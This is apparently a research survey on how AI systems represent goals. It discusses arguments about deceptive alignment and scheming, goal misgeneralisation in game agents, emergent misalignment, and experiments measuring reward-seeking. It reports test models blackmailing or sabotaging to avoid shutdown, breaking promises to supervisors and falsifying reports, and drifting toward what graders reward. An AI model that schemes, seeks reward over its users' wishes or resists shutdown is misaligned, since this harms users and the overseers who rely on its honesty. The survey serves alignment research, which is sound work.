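A goal such as being honest involves a complicated concept, but a system that predicts what people say and do probably already represents that concept. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the system's objective could "point to" this knowledge instead of containing its own copy. The argument from description length favors this way of storing goals because it would shorten the system's description.

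In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) describes how training might produce such a pointer. Early in training, a system relies on *proxies*, rough stand-ins for what training rewards. If training rewards gold coins, the proxy might be a crude coin detector. Meanwhile the system builds a model of the world, which Hubinger expects to improve faster than the proxies because most early gains come from understanding the environment. Once the model represents coins more accurately than the detector does, the system would score better if it used the model's concept of a coin to choose its actions. Training therefore gradually replaces the detector with a pointer to that concept.

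The argument for a shared state also applies to choosing actions, which is one more task that uses the state. The model uses the same encoding of a coin to predict where coins will be and to decide to collect them.

A pointer can be simple but wrong. Hubinger's example is a duckling that treats the first thing it sees as its mother. The rule is short, but it fails if a person is there when the duckling hatches, and learning more about ducks does not correct it. Similarly, a system's goal might point to what a particular person says, or to the reward signal, which could mean either the result of the scoring formula or a value in a computer's memory. Hubinger thinks systems are unlikely to have the signal itself as their goal, because it is usually complicated to specify in terms of a system's surroundings. Training could separate these possibilities, for instance by changing the value in memory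 but not people's instructions.

Using a pointer also takes time, because the system has to work out which actions serve the goal. Hubinger and colleagues compare this with human evolution, in which people were selected for passing on their genes but evolved to care directly about food and pain. A child who cared only about having descendants would have to reason that stubbing a toe slightly reduces the chance of having children twenty years later. A proxy such as avoiding pain makes that reasoning unnecessary. Proxies work well as long as their link to the goal is stable, so again we should least expect a system to represent the goal when the goal is fixed and the environment doesn't change.

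### How many bits a simpler goal saves

Hubinger further argues from description length that training will tend to produce schemers. In a simplified picture, a system consists of a world model, a planning method and a goal. Any system that does well needs much the same model and planning method, so only the goals differ in length. A full copy of a complicated training objective is long, and a correct pointer to it is shorter. Hubinger claims that some simple long-term goal unrelated to the objective is shorter still, because a system with such a goal can work out for itself that it should follow the objective during training. The disadvantage is that this extra reasoning slows the system.

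Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, replies that the saving is probably tiny. Every system in this comparison has to represent the training objective somewhere, so the saving depends on how many extra bits it takes to make that objective the goal. It isn't obvious why pointing to a complicated concept should take more bits than pointing to a simple one. If a system did list its concepts from simplest to most complicated, pointing to entry 15 would take 4 bits and pointing to entry 125,355 would take 17. Even with 2⁵⁰ concepts, or about a million billion, an efficient code needs no more than 50 bits on average. At one bit per parameter, a schemer would save about 50 parameters out of perhaps a trillion.

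Storing a concept twice could waste many more parameters. Carlsmith assumes that at most 1% of a trillion-parameter model represents concepts as complex as honesty, and that the model knows at least 10,000 of them, so each takes at most a million parameters. The criticism therefore depends on sharing, since choosing between goals takes few parameters only if the system stores each concept once and can reuse it.

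Carlsmith adds that scheming may need extra machinery, for example to decide when to stop cooperating. The argument also has an odd implication: if training strongly favoured the simplest long-term goal, and that goal happened to be maximising hydrogen, then a system trained to collect gold coins should end up caring about hydrogen. If concepts that matter during training are easier to point to, that helps explain why this outcome seems implausible, but it also makes the intended goal simpler to represent. Carlsmith finds the simplicity argument considerably less persuasive than the argument from the number of possible goals. Hubinger agrees that the size of the difference matters, and says that a bias of ten bits would be much easier to overcome than one of ten thousand.

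A system that isn't scheming can also learn the objective as it runs. *Does SGD produce deceptive alignment* points out that a system could aim to find out what the objective is and follow it, although such a goal may be unlikely to appear early in training.

### Counting goals

According to the counting argument for scheming, training will probably produce a system that schemes, because far more possible goals would lead it to scheme than to behave well for the right reasons. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would imply that networks always memorise. They cite a network trained on 992 sums of four-digit numbers. Far more functions are right on those sums and wrong on others than are right on all sums, yet the network learned to solve new ones. They argue that the mistake is to treat every possibility as equally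 likely.

*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem. Suppose an equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and we draw a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. The chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is ⅓ if we choose its two ends at random, ½ if we choose its distance from the centre, and ¼ if we choose its midpoint. The share of possible goals that are harmful likewise depends on how we describe the goals. The post still treats such counts as some evidence, though weaker the less they reflect how training works.

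In a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes replies that counting and simplicity amount to the same argument. A short specification leaves more bits free to take any value, so a larger share of all possible settings contain it. The same reasoning favoured one shared map over seven separate ones. Counting weight settings instead of functions can favour networks that generalise, which answers the comparison with memorising. But the strength of the case for schemers then depends on how much goals differ in length, and Carlsmith's estimate suggests that the difference is small.

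Belrose and Pope also doubt that trained networks have a separate place for a goal. They suggest that a network learns many habits for different contexts, and that a "goal" is just a convenient summary of them. They quote Beren Millidge's argument that fully separating the goal is inefficient, because the system has to keep information that matters only for goals it doesn't have. The grid example supports this argument for a system with a single goal, but not for one that has to pursue many.

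Even when a system has an explicit goal, that goal may describe its behaviour badly. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planner that generates many plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If it generates enough plans, it might pick an absurd one that exploits the classifier's errors, such as constantly cleaning the operating theatre and never operating. Finding a goal encoded in a system therefore doesn't show that the system will pursue it sensibly in new situations.

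### Predictions

The arguments lead to different predictions for the three kinds of goal.

| Training | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Many stated goals in one environment | One encoding of the environment, and a compact encoding of the goal that also works for new goals | A separate encoding of the environment for each goal |
| One fixed goal in stable surroundings | Habits and proxies, with no separate goal to edit | An editable goal, although habits would have been enough |
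| Many tasks under one grader's standard | One encoding of the standard, covering the parts that the tasks test | An unrelated encoding of the standard for each task |

The idea of a pointer leads to a further prediction. Suppose a system has learned to write long answers because its grader likes them, and then reads that the grader now prefers short ones. If its goal points to its knowledge of the grader, its answers should become shorter in every kind of task, without any new rewards. If training stored a copy of the old standard, its answers should stay long until new rewards change them. A change in only some tasks would suggest that the system had not stored the new fact where it could use it for all its tasks, as happened when Park's network learned about Atlantis from distances.

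Even if the system's behavior changed in every task, that would not reveal its motive. A reward-seeker would write shorter answers, but so would a schemer or a system that wanted to do what the grader asked. To tell them apart, we need situations where they would act differently, such as a chance to earn a high score with work that the grader would reject on closer inspection, or a chance to act when no further training will follow.

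## What trained systems show about how goals are represented

Researchers first studied learned goals in small agents that play simple video games, because they could move the rewarded object and see whether the agent followed it. In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and earns a reward only by reaching a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). When they put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues something other than what training rewarded.

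An agent that ignores the coin still runs into it fairly often. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 such levels collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The first agent may have this small advantage only because it is better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The training levels had many different layouts, but the coin was always at the end of the level, so the rewards didn't distinguish between pursuing the coin and pursuing the end. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it. This is a surprisingly small change, since an agent that ignored the coin would lose less than 1% of the total reward if it missed about 45% of the randomly placed coins, as the baseline agent did. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over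 the rightmost 20% of each level was also enough for an agent to handle coins placed anywhere.

A little variety did not always work so well. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the corner region in which the cheese could appear. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. When training doesn't distinguish between two possible goals, the network's own biases determine which one it pursues. An agent trained to reach a yellow line later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it went to the gem 89% of the time.

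The original CoinRun agents fit the prediction that training on a goal that never varies produces habits and proxies, since an agent can run right without representing a coin. Each agent learned two different proxies. Its actor, which chose its moves, learned to move right, while its critic, which predicted its future reward, learned to value a location.

### Moving the cheese inside a network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined the activations of one of the maze agents, a network with 3.5 million parameters. During training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five region at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

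Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the network had to choose between the two. Using three distances, such as the distance from the fork to the cheese, they predicted its choice correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict its choice even after they controlled for the number of steps. The network therefore seems more likely to go to cheese that is close in a straight line, even when the path to it is long.

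About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers. In 11 of these grids, high values marked the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced these 11 grids with the corresponding ones from another maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Setting one of the 32,768 numbers to a high value often sent the network to the matching part of the maze.

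These edits gave only partial control. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the network's average probability of taking each step of the direct path to a chosen square was 0.647 when the researchers edited one grid and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways.

The cheese's position varied during training, but only within one corner of the maze. This variation may be why the network had an editable encoding of the cheese's location. But that location is a fact about the maze, and editing it does not show why the network moves toward cheese. Moving toward nearby cheese and moving toward the corner look more like two competing habits than a single goal.

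### One character in many contexts

Language models learn from text by many writers, and a writer's character affects what they write on every subject. A network can therefore predict text better if it encodes the writer's character in a form it can use across subjects. Similarly, Karvonen's chess network encoded the players' skill.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code also made it behave badly in conversations unrelated to code, which they called *emergent misalignment*. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same effect after training on incorrect answers in several other fields. The effect also appeared in models without safety training and in models trained by reinforcement learning, which makes well-rewarded outputs more likely. If a model had a separate habit for each subject, training it on insecure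 code should not have affected its other answers.

To find out what had changed, researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many directions, called *features*, only a few of which are active at once. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* identifies a "toxic persona" feature with a particularly strong effect. Strengthening it made models misbehave, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data also reversed the misalignment, even when the data was unrelated to ethics or safety.

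In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for such features in four open-weight models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Strengthening a single feature made ordinary models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

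The fine-tuning therefore seems to activate a character that the model already learned from human writing. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this by identifying the persona directions before any harmful fine-tuning. It also cites a study in which separately fine-tuned models developed nearly the same direction, and another in which different narrow tasks changed overlapping parts of the weights.

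This is good evidence for a shared variable, because one edit changes answers on many subjects. But the variable seems to describe a character rather than a goal. A model that imitates a villain can give harmful answers about medicine and money without pursuing any particular outcome.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also complicates the character explanation by showing that the misalignment is broad but uneven. A model's activations on a question before fine-tuning helped to predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. A single variable could still produce this pattern if it affects the answers to some questions more than others. Fine-tuning also shifted the activations for training and test questions in fairly similar ways, as we would expect if both depended on the same variable. The overlap was only moderate to high, so some of the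 changes may be specific to certain questions.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers a different explanation, that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart. It proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while training it to preserve its earlier in-character answers to questionnaires. If the assistant still became harmful while the other characters stayed distinct, the model could have changed character without this collapse.

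### What carries over from alignment training

If one variable controls a model's character, training the model to behave well in one context should improve its behaviour in others. In practice, how far the improvement spreads depends on the kind of training.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of training for Claude, Anthropic's language model. The main test put a model in fictional situations where it could achieve its goal or avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Before extra training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

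They first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which it did not misbehave. For a second version of the data, they told the model to think carefully about ethics and openness while it wrote its answers, then removed that instruction before training. These answers explained the reasons for behaving well. In a third data set, which was much less like the test, a user facing a dilemma asked for advice, and the model gave an answer that followed its constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave.

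| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| Similar dilemmas, with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The model trained to give advice did best in those audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had also trained on similar dilemmas, almost never chose blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

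In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Training on the constitutional documents also improved results in the separate audits, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

The near-copies of the test seem to have taught the model to refuse in one kind of scene, while the advice and documents seem to have changed something that affects more situations. The reason for the difference is less clear. The advice data worked well only after Claude rewrote the answers to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the model still misbehaved in 19% of cases, so the quality of the answers mattered a great deal and changing the kind of conversation was not enough.

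Some of the results also suggest that the model has more than one character. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. Changing a name should have little effect if one encoding of values controlled the model's behaviour everywhere, so both results make more sense if the model encodes several characters and the context determines which one it uses. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model relies on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about badly behaved AI.

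Training on the same examples of good behaviour can also lead to different values. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about how they should behave, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour. Models with the same fine-tuning could adopt different values if the earlier documents differed. The examples fitted more than one set of values, and the documents influenced which set the model learned.

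How far good behaviour spreads may also depend on the model. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning on traits such as truthfulness led to broad improvements on other tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced this with the open model GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker results with other models. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

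### Teaching models false facts about their grader

Whenever the grader rewards what users want, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that tries to do what its users want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by teaching models that the grader and the users disagree.

They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents about a world where the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and users prefer single ones. A second copy learned the reverse. The documents described only what the grader and the users preferred, because a model could simply imitate descriptions of how AI systems behave. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and compared how often they used double quotes. If the rates are R₁ for the first copy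 and R₂ for the second, the measure is

ln [R₁ / (1 − R₁)] − ln [R₂ / (1 − R₂)].

A positive value means the model's choices tend to agree with the grader. For example, if the two copies use double quotes 80% and 50% of the time, the odds are four times as high in the first copy, so the measure is the natural log of 4, or about 1.4.

The users' opposing preference is essential because a model that learned only which style the grader liked might adopt that style to please users. In earlier experiments, Højmark and colleagues taught models about one party at a time, and the models assumed that other parties agreed with it. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that European law favoured a certain style and concluded that the leadership must want it too.

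Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It gave the right answer in most cases, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations. They think this is because the original model already favoured the grader and the extra training was too weak to reverse it.

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that did not include safety training. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law, with three features of coding style and both directions of disagreement for each pair. On average over 14 evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against every other party. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts that did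 not involve the grader, so they had not simply become more responsive to the documents.

Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a tool it needed to finish its task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing tasks and leaders who want honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

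| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In the early checkpoint, the odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high when the grader rewarded finishing the task. In the late checkpoint, they were about 68 times as high. A second test, in which the model could falsify official reports, gave a similar result.

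The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finished tasks did not make it less honest. The two copies differed so much because the other one became honest when it learned that the grader rewards honesty, even though its documents described leaders who preferred the opposite.

This comes close to testing whether a model's goal points to its knowledge of the grader or is a stored copy of the old standard. The late checkpoint's behaviour changed greatly without any new rewards, which favours the first possibility.

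The effect grew clearly over training in short programming problems and the promise test, but less consistently in coding tasks with ethical dilemmas and more realistic programming exercises. Reward-seeking may therefore be a habit that only certain contexts activate, and Højmark and colleagues treat it as a property of a model on a particular kind of task. Alternatively, the models may have failed to recall the documents in some tasks, in which case the uneven results would reflect differences in memory more than in goals. A late checkpoint may also have learned to act like a system taking a test, which pays attention to the grader only when a situation looks like a test.

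Training models to cheat on tests produced a related effect. It increased the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points in the open model gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in another open model, Kimi K2.5. Learning only a list of tricks for passing tests would not explain this shift, so the training probably strengthened something more general.

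Editing a model's activations could provide more direct evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Anthropic on Claude Fable 5, where steering the model's activations against its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward during training. This suggests that the model uses the representation, but not that it uses the same encoding for every task.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This is evidence that reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seeking, but it does not refute the results for o3, which came from a different model and training run.

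### How a trait spreads during training

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the different training pressures on a trait. It is meant to let researchers compare and test what have so far been mostly qualitative arguments about these pressures.

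A separate paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), shows how to calculate the change in a trait from one training step to the next. It uses the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. Let s be how strongly an answer shows the trait, and let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability. If T is the average level of the trait and each answer's score stays fixed, then

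T(after) − T(before) = Cov(ω, s).

The covariance on the right is positive when answers that show the trait gain more probability than the rest. For example, suppose half of a model's answers mention the grader. These pass their tests 60% of the time, and the others pass 40% of the time. If a training step multiplies the probability of every passing answer by 1.2 and of every failing answer by 0.8, answers that mention the grader gain 4% on average and the others lose 4%. The share that mention the grader therefore rises from 50% to 52%.

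The trait can spread without causing the success. Mentioning the grader would spread just as fast if it only tended to accompany careful work. In the paper's simulations, changing how the trait was distributed among the answers changed how it spread but did not change the course of the reward at all. A rising reward is therefore not enough to tell which traits are spreading with it.

*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Suppose, for example, that a model makes 10,000 attempts in a single environment. In 10% of them it uses a habit that works only there, and in 0.1% it reasons about what the grader will reward. If both always succeed, training strengthens the habit 1,000 times and the reasoning 10 times. If the model instead makes the same number of attempts spread evenly across 200 environments, each with its own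 local habit, training strengthens each habit only five times but still strengthens the reasoning 10 times in total.

The two are equal at 100 environments. If the reasoning were ten times rarer at the start, they would be equal at 1,000. The more detailed toy model in *Physics of RL* has a similar trade-off. Reward-seeking can start out rarer and still dominate after more diverse training, and the boundary is roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales.

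The argument from pooling examples also applies to strategies, under the same assumption. Training in all 200 environments strengthens reasoning about the grader only if the model uses the same mechanism in each of them. If the model learns to reason about the grader separately in each environment, it has learned only local habits. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) suggests the term *cognitive pattern* for a computation that influences a model's actions and that particular contexts can activate. Local habits and general strategies are both cognitive patterns, but more contexts activate a general strategy, and one model can contain both.

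The experiments on o3 compare earlier and later checkpoints of one run, so they do not test the prediction about variety. A direct test would train several copies of a model with the same amount of reinforcement learning but a different number of environments for each, then apply Højmark and colleagues' measure to every copy.

Training on varied environments also favours any other strategy that works in all of them, such as trying to do what the user wants. In CoinRun, a few varied levels helped agents learn the intended goal because an agent that pursued the coin earned more than one that ran to the right. A reward-seeker that judges its grader correctly never earns less than a model that tries to do what users want, and it earns more whenever the grader makes mistakes it can exploit. Adding environments will therefore not remove reward-seeking unless reward-seeking scores worse in some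 of them.
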